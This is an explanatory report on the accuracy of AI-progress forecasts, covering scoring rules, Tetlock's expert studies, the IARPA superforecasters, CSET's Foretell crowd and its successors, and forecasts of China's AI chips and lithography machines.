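# How well experts forecast AI progress, in China and in general

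## How forecasts of technical progress are made and scored

Forecasting AI progress means estimating what AI systems will be able to do, and when. The practice is as old as the field. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) traces it to the Dartmouth conference of the 1950s, whose attendees answered a poll about future progress. Governments now want such estimates for budgets, export controls and defence planning, and many of their questions are about China, especially how soon its developers will match the leading American models and chips. They mostly ask domain experts, or specialists, who are forecasters chosen for their knowledge of the subject, such as machine-learning researchers and China analysts. Generalists are forecasters without such specialist knowledge.

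If a specialist tells a minister that Chinese AI will have more or less caught up in two years, the minister needs a way to judge what that forecast is worth. This requires a record of many forecasts, each worded so that it could turn out wrong, and some idea of how well a person with no expertise would have done on the same questions. Credentials don't show that someone forecasts well, and a single correct forecast may be luck.

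### What makes a forecast checkable

A forecast worded as "more or less caught up" could hardly turn out wrong. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, note that "might happen" can mean a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, and that forecasters whose predictions seem wrong fall back on the stock defences that the event nearly happened or will still happen. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, examined old forecasts with the same concern. One from 1972 put the concentration of carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can check. Another, from 1964, predicted "reliable" weather forecasts some time between 1972 and 1988, but nobody can now say how accurate they had to be to count as reliable. Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to score if the data are missing. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14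 and over in 2000, but researchers later found two sources that disagreed, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

A checkable version of the specialist's claim might give a 70% probability that, on 31 December 2028, the best publicly available Chinese model will score within three points of the best American one on a named benchmark, according to a named public table. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. This forecast has a probability, a deadline and resolution criteria, which are rules written in advance for deciding what happened (the decision is called the resolution). The drawback of this precision is that the minister presumably cares about economic and military strength, and a gap on one benchmark may be a poor guide to either.

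### Surveys, panels, tournaments and markets

In a survey, researchers put the same questions to a group of specialists, usually once, and report the median answer. Surveys are cheap and reach many people, but respondents seldom face consequences for being wrong, and their answers can vary greatly depending on which milestone they are asked about. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Some of that gap is reasonable, because automation also requires firms to deploy the machines. But framing the same definition differently can also shift the estimates by 10 to 15 years.

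The Delphi method adds further rounds of questions, with feedback between them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran a Delphi panel, although they used it to rank research questions rather than to make forecasts. Of the 32 experts they invited, 15 answered a set of open questions. The facilitators summarised the answers and sent them back for discussion, and 12 participants then rated the items on the resulting list. In a forecasting Delphi, participants would revise dates or probabilities instead.

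In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for the same questions, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. In a prediction market, participants trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of 60%. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) reports that its best polls of forecasters, combined with good statistics, often did as well as markets or better, although economists often prefer markets. How forecasts are collected seems to matter less than whether someone later checks them, which can be done for a survey with dated questions as well as for a market.

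### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores are averaged over all questions, and lower is better. A forecaster who gave 80% to an event that happened scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the event had not happened, the score would have been 0.8² = 0.64. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question, which is the chance level. Drawing a probability at random between 0% and 100% averages 0.33 (the mean of p² over that range is one third). Flipping a coin to choose between 0% and 100% averages 0.5.

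The error is squared so that forecasters get their best expected score by announcing the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but announces p, their expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The announcement doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q. A forecaster who believes 70% and says so expects a score of 0.21, while one who believes 70% but says 100% to sound decisive expects 0.30, which is worse. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

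Published scores use two scales that are easy to confuse. Many studies add up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for every possible answer, "no" as well as "yes". This doubles the score of a yes-or-no question compared with scoring "yes" alone, and makes 2 the worst result. On that scale, *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) gives the chance level for a question with C possible answers as (C − 1)/C, which is 0.5 for two answers and 0.67 for three.

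The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and here higher is better. The two rules part company over confident mistakes:

| Probability given to the event | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Log score if it happens | Log score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
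| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

If a forecaster raises a probability from 90% to 99% and the event does not happen, the penalty grows by about a fifth under the Brier rule but doubles under the logarithmic rule. At 100%, the log score is minus infinity, and the forecaster's average stays there however good their later forecasts are.

Many questions about technology have a quantity as their answer, such as next year's top score on a benchmark. The forecaster then gives a distribution, often by dividing the range into bins and placing a probability on each. An ordinary Brier score treats every wrong bin alike, however far it is from the true value. If the bins are below 40, 40–60, 60–80 and above 80, and the true value is 70, a forecaster who gives them 10%, 60%, 20% and 10% is nearer than one who gives them 60%, 10%, 20% and 10%, but both get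 the same score. A common remedy is to turn each boundary into a yes-or-no question (will the value be below 40, below 60, below 80?) and average the three Brier scores, which gives 0.17 for the first forecaster and 0.29 for the second. If the forecaster has drawn a smooth curve, the log score uses the height of the curve at the true value.

### Why beating chance proves little

A forecaster can beat 0.25 by choosing easy questions or by knowing one crude fact. Suppose that only one in ten of the events on a list happens. A person who says 10% every time, without reading the questions, will average 0.09. A specialist who scores 0.15 on the same list comfortably beats chance but does worse than that person. The first person is also perfectly calibrated, because calibration measures only how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. But this person lacks discrimination, the ability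 to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not.

For technical progress, two simple baselines set a more demanding standard. The no-change forecast predicts that today's value will persist, and trend extrapolation continues the past trend by a fixed rule. If the best score on a benchmark was 40% last year and is 55% now, the no-change forecast for next year is 55% and a straight line gives 70%. If the result turns out to be 72%, a specialist who predicted 60% was closer than the no-change forecast but much further off than the straight line. The analyst should fix the rule beforehand, because some curve will fit any outcome afterwards. A straight line can also give impossible results, such as a score of 115% on this benchmark four years from now.

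Extrapolation has sometimes produced accurate forecasts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that Russell and Norvig, in the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Even well-informed people find it hard to beat baselines of this kind, and individual participants in a large 2022 tournament on existential risks failed to do so.

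### Tetlock's experts

Much of the present doubt about expert forecasts goes back to *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), for which the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists in politics and economics over almost twenty years. According to a detailed review, *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, the participants typically had a doctorate and averaged twelve years of experience. Each question offered three outcomes, such as growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and the expert divided ten points among them.

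The experts' forecasts were barely more accurate than giving each of the three answers equal probability. Rules that extrapolated from the recent past were more accurate than the experts, and more elaborate statistical models were much more accurate. The experts did no better inside their own fields than outside them. Those who drew on many small considerations (Tetlock's "foxes") outperformed those who applied one big idea to everything ("hedgehogs").

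The popular summary, that experts are no better than dart-throwing chimpanzees, overstates these results. Berkeley undergraduates also answered the questions and did far worse than the experts. The questions offered three answers, none of them absurd, which made it easier for an equal split of probability among them to score well. Tetlock and colleagues point out that participants had little reason to try hard, because the study held no formal competition and promised them anonymity. The literature review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* notes that there were no amateurs of proven skill at the time to compare with the experts. The study gives good grounds for preferring a simple rule to an expert's unaided judgment, but not for preferring a generalist to an expert.

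The dates for some of the long-range questions have since passed. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not border changes. Expertise may therefore improve forecasts on some subjects and not others, so it is unsafe to assume that findings about politics apply to AI.

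### The IARPA tournament and the superforecasters

The amateurs of proven skill came from a forecasting tournament sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community. Five university groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities on questions ranging from the price of oil to clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped to lead, won every year.

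*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years, which covered 199 questions. The project began with 2,246 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, with or without a short training in probability. After the first year, they put the 60 best performers, about the top 2%, in five teams of twelve. These were the original superforecasters, a term for generalists chosen for their record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments.

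In the second year, untrained volunteers working alone averaged 0.23 in the first week of a question and 0.13 in its last week (the published figures, halved to fit the scale used above). The superforecasters averaged 0.125 and 0.035. The superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as the untrained volunteers were in the last, when far more information was available.

If the first year's ranking had been luck, the top 60 should have slipped back towards the average in the second year, but they did not. Part of their lead may come from being put in elite teams and given a flattering title, and Tetlock and colleagues concede that they had not yet separated these effects from talent. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a study of tournament forecasts and the written reasoning behind them, finds that past accuracy is still the strongest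 signal for picking good forecasters, and that the quality of their explanations is a useful second signal.

The experiment has two limitations that matter for the minister's question. It compared volunteers with each other and had no separate group of subject specialists answering the same questions, so it could not show that superforecasters beat experts. Also, most of its questions were, according to Muehlhauser, about events one to six months ahead, while the minister's is about two years ahead.

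### Why averaging helps

An aggregate forecast combines many people's forecasts into one, often by taking the median. Part of its advantage over individual forecasts is arithmetic. Suppose two people give 60% and 90% to an event that happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.01, an average of 0.085. The mean of their forecasts, 75%, scores 0.0625. The improvement of 0.0225 equals the variance of the two forecasts, and it would be the same if the event had not happened. A mean forecast can never score worse than its members do on average, and its advantage grows as they disagree more. In Tetlock's earlier study, the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs because their extreme errors cancelled out.

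Averaging forecasts does not cancel errors that all the forecasters share. If every member of a panel has read the same mistaken report on Chinese chip production, their average will repeat the mistake and look like a consensus. But if ten people each arrive at 70% from different evidence, the pooled evidence may warrant 90%, which is more confidence than any of them has alone. The Good Judgment Project therefore pushed its averages away from 50%, a step known as extremizing. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues found that extremizing helped most with large crowds of people working independently and was unnecessary for the superforecaster teams, who had already shared what they knew.

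Tetlock and colleagues credit the statistical steps in the winning method, weighting and extremizing, with a gain of 35% over a plain average. They credit recruitment, training and teamwork with roughly 10% each. A fair comparison of specialists and generalists must therefore match crowds with crowds or individuals with individuals, because the median forecast of forty generalists will usually beat a lone professor's, which is very little evidence about expertise.

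### Why AI might be different

A machine-learning researcher may see results months before they are published, know which training runs are under way, and perhaps know which benchmark contains faulty questions that will keep scores below 100%. A China analyst may read procurement notices that generalists have never heard of. Such private knowledge could be decisive in forecasts a year or two ahead, and few of Tetlock's political experts probably had anything equivalent.

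The case for generalists starts with base rates, the frequencies with which similar things have happened before. Examples include how often chipmakers deliver on the date they announced and how long earlier gaps between leading and following countries took to close. The Good Judgment Project trained people to begin with such comparisons. Specialists can neglect them when focused on the details of the present case, and those who have staked a career on one theory of how AI advances risk the hedgehog's mistake of interpreting everything through it. Specialists also get little practice at forecasting. Weather forecasters are well calibrated, and *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* connects calibration with the frequency and kind of feedback people receive. An AI researcher learns quickly whether an experiment worked, but rarely gets feedback on a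 forecast that gives a probability and a date. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

The subject matter also differs. A civil war has few precedents, and they are dissimilar, whereas computing hardware and benchmark scores produce long series of numbers that anyone can extend with a spreadsheet. This helps generalists at least as much as specialists. Questions about China involve both kinds of material, because the performance of a Chinese model may follow a trend, while the supply of chips to train it can depend on a single decision in Washington or Beijing.

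## The Foretell crowd and US–China technology trends

Foretell was a website where a crowd forecast trends in technology and security, many of them involving the United States and China. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, started it as a pilot in 2020. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) reports that about 1,000 people had registered by October 2020, mostly graduate students in relevant fields. Because they were neither established specialists nor generalists with a proven record, Foretell's results are evidence about well-informed crowds and cannot settle whether specialists or generalists forecast better.

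The platform continued after the pilot under two other names. In 2022 it became INFER (Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk), run by a security research laboratory at the University of Maryland and Cultivate Labs, the company that had built the website. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy provided seed funding, and the organisers hoped to add classified sites for government users, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024), which replaced INFER. *RAND’s 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024) reports that RAND and Cultivate Labs rebranded the platform in February 2024 and that RAND formally launched the new initiative that September. Its forecasters included RAND analysts, members of the public, and paid "pro forecasters" with experience in the subject and high accuracy rankings.

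The programme has since ended, and a read-only archive has replaced the live site. RAND's notice there gives no date or reason for the closure. In May 2025, RAND (2025) still wrote that the initiative aimed to lead the world in crowd forecasting on policy questions. The archive was online by 1 August 2026, so the programme closed between those dates.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative archive covers all three versions of the platform and includes 3,433 forecasters, about 201,000 forecasts and 298 scored questions. Its leaderboards rank people by relative Brier score, which measures each forecaster's accuracy against the rest of the crowd. These rankings don't show whether the crowd itself was more accurate than a simple rule. The best evidence on that is a small test from Foretell's first year.

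### Splitting a large question into trends

Crowds forecast specific near-term events well but struggle with the big questions that policymakers care about, according to Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020). For example, nobody can score a forecast of whether tension between the United States and China will grow. CSET therefore replaced the big question with a cluster of small ones, using a simplified version of a proposal by Tetlock.

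Page and colleagues began with three scenarios for 2025, which differed in whether US–China tension rose or fell and whether the AI industry boomed or declined. (They left out the fourth combination, falling tension and a declining industry, because they considered it unlikely after consulting experts.) For each scenario they listed predictors, meaning developments that would come before it, such as rising tension or more military spending on AI research. Most predictors cannot be observed directly, so the researchers chose one or more metrics to stand for each. For rising tension they used four:

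- the value of trade between the two countries
- the visas for people of "extraordinary" ability that went to Chinese nationals
- the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of China
- Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace

Forecasters saw the past values of each metric and predicted the future ones.

### Trend departure

A forecast of $510 billion in trade tells the minister little unless she knows where trade was already heading. CSET therefore set each forecast beside a projection made from past values alone. The algorithm, a form of exponential smoothing, gives recent values more weight and continues the trend and any seasonal pattern. The trend departure is the distance of a value from this projection, measured in units of the projection's own uncertainty:

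trend departure = (value − projection) ÷ width of the projection's 95% confidence interval

Dividing by the width of the interval puts steady and erratic series on the same scale. In 2019, US–China trade was $109 billion below the projection and the interval was only $71 billion wide, so the departure was −1.5, a large surprise. For 2021, the crowd expected a bigger shortfall of $142 billion, but the unusual 2019 result had widened the interval to $156 billion, so the forecast departure was smaller, at −0.9. CSET called a departure moderate above 0.3 and large above 1, in either direction, and admitted that these limits were arbitrary.

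US–China trade in 2020 is an example of how CSET scored forecasts. The projection was $635 billion, with an interval $151 billion wide. The crowd forecast $510 billion, and actual trade was $560 billion.

- Departure that the crowd forecast: (510 − 635) ÷ 151 = −0.8
- Actual departure: (560 − 635) ÷ 151 = −0.5
- Crowd's error: the difference between the two, about 0.3
- Projection's error: 0.5, because a projection always implies a departure of zero

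The crowd correctly expected trade to fall short of its trend, but overestimated the shortfall. A no-change forecast would have beaten both the crowd and the algorithm, because trade in 2019 had also been about $560 billion. CSET did not include that baseline in its comparison.

Page and colleagues averaged the metrics' departures from trend to address the larger question about tension. In October 2020 the crowd's forecasts for the four tension metrics differed from trend by 0.9, 1.1, 0.5 and 0, with every nonzero difference toward more tension, for an average of 0.6. If trade counted for half the total and Japanese airspace for a tenth, the average would be 0.8. Outcomes can confirm or refute the forecasts about trade or visas, but not the choice of these four metrics to represent "tension" or the weight given to each. Page and colleagues did not calculate a figure for each scenario, because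 with so few metrics a second round of averaging would magnify the errors in these choices.

### The test on sixteen metrics

By March 2021, sixteen metrics had resolved, and CSET compared the crowd with the projection on all of them in a post entitled *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results*. The crowd's mean error was 0.28 and the projection's was 0.54. CSET counted a difference of less than 0.1 as a tie. On that rule the crowd won on nine metrics, the projection won on two, and they tied on five. Nine of the sixteen, with rounded figures, give an idea of the range:

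| Metric | Departure the crowd forecast | Actual departure | Crowd's error | Projection's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote software engineering jobs | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| "Extraordinary ability" (O-1) visas for Chinese citizens | −0.7 | −1.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| News articles on privacy and security | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Americans' unfavourable views of China | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
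| Trade between the US and China | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| AI publications | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Funding for facial recognition companies | 0.0 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Funding for private tech companies | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Computer vision's share of papers | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Luck alone would seldom produce nine wins and two losses. If each side had an even chance on each of the eleven decided metrics, the crowd would win at least nine about 3% of the time. But this calculation assumes the metrics are independent, and several overlap. For example, two measured the Pentagon's spending on AI, and three measured investment in technology companies.

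The size of the crowd's lead also depends heavily on a few metrics. Remote jobs account for about a third of it, and adding visas and privacy news brings the share to about two thirds. Without those three, the mean errors would be roughly 0.25 for the crowd and 0.35 for the projection. Anyone forecasting in the second half of 2020 knew that the pandemic had emptied offices and restricted travel, whereas the projection only extended past numbers. People can use news that has not yet reached the data, which is a good reason to consult them. But this was unusually easy in 2020, and the crowd's lead may be much smaller in an ordinary year.

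Two of the crowd's wrong forecasts were about facial recognition. Forecasters expected funding for the industry and negative press coverage of it to stay close to trend, but both fell well below it. CSET found such errors informative because they show where conventional wisdom is wrong.

CSET urged caution because the sample was small, the forecasts covered periods of different lengths, and some questions stayed open during the period being forecast, so forecasters may have seen part of the answer. Where this last risk seemed high, CSET recalculated the crowd's error from an earlier date and found no material difference in the cases it checked. The trade forecast suggests that timing can still matter. In October 2020, Page and colleagues reported a crowd forecast of $491 billion for that year, against an algorithm's projection of $622 billion. The actual figure was $560 billion, so the crowd's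 forecast at that stage missed by $69 billion and the algorithm's by $62 billion.

Only three of the sixteen metrics concerned China: trade, visas and American opinion. The crowd beat the projection on all three, but that is a very small sample. The other metrics included jobs, research papers, company funding and defence contracts. None of the sixteen measured what a Chinese or American AI system could do. Someone who foresees that trade will fall below its trend may have no idea when a Chinese developer will match the best American model, and the test didn't measure how well the crowd could forecast that.

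### The crowd as a referee between stakeholders

CSET next tried using the crowd to settle disagreements among people with a professional stake in a question. *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement* (Page, 2021) describes a study of the future relationship between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley. Page and his colleagues interviewed and surveyed people from the defence department, industry and universities, and used the interviews to choose 19 metrics. Seventeen stakeholders and 382 people on Foretell then forecast the metrics.

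Ten of the stakeholders expected the relationship to improve over five years, while seven expected it to stay the same or get worse. Page looked for metrics on which the two camps gave different forecasts, since these might explain the larger disagreement. He found three with a statistically significant difference: public confidence in the military, the revenue of the largest technology companies, and the value of those companies' Pentagon contracts. The optimists forecast revenue of $2.6 trillion a year by mid-2024, while the other camp and the crowd both forecast $2.3 trillion. The crowd also agreed with the less optimistic camp on the other two metrics.

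The study also touched on China. The stakeholders gave an average probability of 24% that Chinese forces would fire on another country's vessel in the South China Sea within six months, and the crowd gave 15%. On Chinese technology the crowd's forecasts were the higher ones. It expected China to produce 1.02 highly cited AI papers for every American one in 2023, compared with the stakeholders' 0.98. It also expected Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chipmaker, to earn 19.9% of its revenue from relatively advanced chips by mid-2024, compared with their 16.4%. (The threshold was 28 nanometres or smaller; smaller numbers mean more advanced chips.)

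Page likened the crowd to a reliable third party that can arbitrate such disagreements. The study did not test whether the crowd was reliable, because it compared forecasts before the outcomes were known. The two groups also answered under different conditions. For trends, stakeholders chose one of five broad bands once, while crowd members gave exact figures and could revise them. By November 2021, the crowd had seen a jump in technology funding that the stakeholders could not have known about when they answered.

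Measuring the crowd's accuracy against that of subject-matter experts would have been more useful to policymakers deciding whom to consult. Page and colleagues planned such a comparison in 2020. RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* later compared crowd forecasting with the Delphi method on one narrow subject, China's progress in using light to print chip patterns.

### Resolved questions on Chinese AI and chips

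The archive and older copies of the platform's pages contain individual questions with the crowd's last forecast and the outcome. Four of these questions are more directly about Chinese technology than most of the sixteen metrics were. The last column shows the probability a forecaster would have given the correct answer by treating every option as equally likely.

| Question | Forecasters | Outcome | Crowd's final probability for it | Equal split |
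|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the top five chip-equipment makers' revenue that comes from China, 2021 | 63 | Over 25%, up to 30% | 44% | 20% |
| Share of SMIC's revenue from chips of 28 nanometres or smaller, second half of 2021 | 30 | 15.11% (in the 15–20% range) | 18% | 8% |
| China's share of contributions to the most influential AI projects on GitHub, 2022 | 42 | Under 22% | 57% | 33% |
| A Chinese model among the top three on Chatbot Arena within 12 months, asked in October 2024 | 88 | Yes | 30% | 50% |

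The crowd gave the most probability to the correct range on both the equipment question and the question about GitHub, a site where programmers share code. On both questions, forecasters could use information from the year they were forecasting. The equipment question closed in April 2021, almost four months into the year it covered, and the GitHub question closed when its year was over, though before the official figures came out.

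The SMIC question used the same metric as the stakeholder study. The crowd considered 12–15% the most likely range, just below the result. Its central forecast of 12.5% was somewhat low, even though the crowd had been more optimistic about SMIC's later progress than the stakeholders were. The result was well within the crowd's uncertainty range of about 5% to 24%.

Other questions in the archive concern US government decisions rather than Chinese capability. The crowd gave an 18% probability that the government would add SMIC to its list of companies that need special export licences, which did not happen within the question's time frame. It also gave a 64% probability that none of several other Chinese chip companies would face new export controls, which proved correct.

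These questions were chosen by subject from an archive of 298, so their mix of hits and misses depends on the subject, and they are not a representative sample. They also differ in how many options they had, how long they stayed open, and how much of the answer forecasters could already see. An average over these few questions would be almost no guide to how accurate the crowd was on China in general.

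Only the question about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes between pairs of answers, dealt directly with how good a Chinese AI system would be. The crowd gave a probability of 24% in November 2024 and 30% when the question closed. On 23 January 2025, less than four months after the question opened, the Chinese company DeepSeek took third place with its model R1. The crowd's final forecast has a Brier score of 0.49, much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. A single miss at 30% doesn't prove bad judgment, since three in ten such events should happen, but it means that the crowd has good results here on trade and visas and none on the capability of Chinese models.

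## Forecasts of China's chips and chipmaking machines

Chip supply limits how much AI Chinese developers can train and run, and US export controls restrict which foreign chips they can buy. In *The Lithography Lever*, an October 2026 ChinaTalk podcast, the analyst Aqib Zakaria estimates that China has AI chips of its own design equivalent to about a million Nvidia H100s, while the United States has the equivalent of more than thirty million. Chinese developers can access the equivalent of almost a million more through data centres in Southeast Asia.

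To make more chips at home, China needs lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. According to TrendForce (2025), immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. An immersion machine sharpens the light with a layer of water. It can make chips down to the 7-nanometre generation, the most advanced that SMIC produces in quantity, by printing one layer of the chip in several passes. An EUV machine creates its light by firing lasers at droplets of tin, then steers the light with mirrors in a vacuum, because air absorbs it.

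CSET's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* reports that all of the most advanced AI chips depend on EUV and that the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier. ASML told Reuters (in a report reposted by SemiWiki) that it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. It does sell DUV machines there, and China imported roughly 90 immersion DUV machines a year in 2024 and 2025, according to ChinaTalk. Forecasts of how much AI Chinese firms will be able to run therefore depend largely on when those firms will build their own machines.

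### RAND's comparison of specialists with a crowd

In October 2024, RAND asked the analysts and members of the public on its forecasting platform two questions about Chinese lithography. It later compared their answers with those of a Delphi panel. Ying Yi Dang, the RAND technology fellow who helped write the questions, told the RAND Forecasting Initiative that her team would compare the platform's forecasters with RAND analysts. If the panel consisted of those analysts, its members were policy specialists and not necessarily experts in optics or chipmaking.

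*Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024) required immersion machines that could process at least 140 wafers an hour for a "yes". *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024) set the threshold at 90 wafers an hour. Each threshold was about half the speed of ASML's latest model of that type. Machines used only for research, prototype development or demonstration did not count.

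| Machine | Deadline | Crowd's final probability of "yes" (November 2024) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV, at least 140 wafers an hour | Before 1 January 2026 | 37% | Almost certainly no |
| EUV, at least 90 wafers an hour | Before 1 January 2030 | 45% | Not yet due |

RAND never resolved the DUV question, but public reports clearly suggest that the answer is "no". In July 2026, half a year after the deadline, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a Shanghai company had begun manufacturing immersion machines for the first time. If the answer is "no", the crowd's 37% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.14, which is better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. But a forecaster who said 5% because China's leading lithography firm had never sold an immersion machine would have scored 0.0025.

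ThinkTankWeekly, a website that summarises policy reports, says the Delphi group in the RAND study was slightly more accurate than the crowd. RAND's abstract describes an assessment of the two methods but does not state which was more accurate. When the report came out in May 2026, only the DUV deadline had passed, so any claim about accuracy can rest on one outcome at most. Because that event did not happen, any forecast below the crowd's 37% would have been more accurate, whether the Delphi group's members understood lithography well or just doubted Chinese announcements in general.

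According to the same summary, the two groups named similar factors, and the panel stressed how little time China had. One member of the crowd argued for a fast advance in a comment on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's website. This forecaster thought that former ASML employees might already have helped China bring a copy of ASML's newest EUV machine to the testing stage. The forecaster also thought that Washington might let China buy a restricted machine, or an intermediary might obtain one secretly, and Chinese engineers could then take it apart. Another participant replied that any serious rival to ASML would still have to offer DUV machines, since chipmakers use both kinds. The first forecaster's arguments are about how China might get a design. They are weaker reasons to expect a machine that runs reliably at 140 wafers an hour, which usually takes years of adjustment in a working factory.

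The crowd also had little incentive to be careful. RAND told participants in advance that it would not score either question, because the people who requested the forecasts were interested in a longer time horizon. The same platform's crowd was much more sceptical on a lithography question that did count towards scores. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In 2022, will the Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment Co. list a new* (2022) asked whether China's leading lithography firm, known as SMEE, would add a new machine to the products on its website that year. The 60 participants' final forecast was 3%, and SMEE listed nothing new. But that question was easier, because the forecast was made in November, with only two months of the year left, and a forecast of no change would have done just as well.

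### The Chinese AI Chips tournament

Metaculus, a public forecasting website, opened a tournament on Chinese AI chips in December 2023. Metaculus' *Chinese AI Chips* (2023) says the tournament is meant to support research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and to improve US policy. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the institute, wrote the questions and a primer for forecasters. A second round in January 2024 added broader questions about Chinese AI. The tournament runs until 2033, so it may not offer a useful record for years.

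A question that has since resolved opened on the day the second round began. It was whether a Chinese firm would make a large order of AI chips from the United States or its allies before 2027. Metaculus' *Will a Chinese firm make a large order of U.S. or U.S.-allied* (2024) shows that the answer was yes and that the median forecast among 29 forecasters was 50%. The middle half of the forecasts ran from 22% to 75%, so the forecasters disagreed a good deal.

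The crowd's "baseline score" was −11.3. Metaculus calculates this score by comparing a forecast with chance on a logarithmic scale. For a yes-or-no question, where p is the probability given to what actually happened, the formula is:

baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

A forecast of 100% for the correct answer scores 100 points, 50% scores 0, and 25% scores −100. Metaculus averages the score over time, so the crowd, which ended at 50% but scored −11.3, must have given the correct answer a lower probability for part of the period. A constant forecast of about 46% would have received the same score, and a constant 50% would have done slightly better.

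Its "peer score", which compares a forecast with those of the other participants, was 4.0. A positive score means the crowd's median did a little better than its members typically did, as normally happens when forecasts are averaged. The two scores are consistent, because the crowd can beat most of its members even when all of them know very little.

The question is also a poor test of knowledge about chipmaking, since even detailed knowledge of SMIC's factories would have helped a forecaster little. Whether a Chinese firm orders Nvidia chips depends on what the US government allows and what the Chinese government discourages, and both have changed their policies repeatedly.

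### Dating China's machines from ASML's history

Both crowds gave a probability for a fixed deadline. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (2026), by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, instead estimates dates from a base rate, the time the same work took the only company that has finished it. It forecasts when two types of Chinese machines will reach large-scale commercial use: DUV machines that can make 7-nanometre chips, and EUV machines for chips of 5 nanometres or better.

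The forecaster measures how many years the earlier developers took to get from a starting point to the milestone, then adds that number to the year China reached a comparable starting point. AI Futures Project does this in two ways. The industry method starts from the beginning of serious work on the technology, while the product method starts from the ASML machine that most resembles China's best current one. Because the starting points are uncertain, each method gives an early and a late date.

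| Milestone and method | Earlier history | Gap | China's starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV, industry (early) | First DUV research machine, 1988, to 7 nm production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, 2018 | 30 years | Founding of SMEE, 2002 | 2032 |
| DUV, industry (late) | ASML's first DUV machine, 1991, to TSMC's 7 nm production, 2018 | 27 years | SMEE's first DUV machine, 2011 | 2038 |
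| DUV, product (early) | ASML's machines of 2007 to its first 7 nm-capable model, 2015 | 8 years | Prototype from the Chinese firm Yuliangsheng, 2025 | 2033 |
| DUV, product (late) | ASML's machines of 2007 to TSMC's 7 nm production, 2018 | 11 years | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2036 |
| EUV, industry (early) | First EUV consortium, 1997, to TSMC's 5 nm production, 2020 | 23 years | "Made in China 2025" plan, 2015 | 2038 |
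| EUV, industry (late) | First EUV consortium, 1997, to TSMC's 5 nm production, 2020 | 23 years | Serious Chinese development, 2021 | 2044 |
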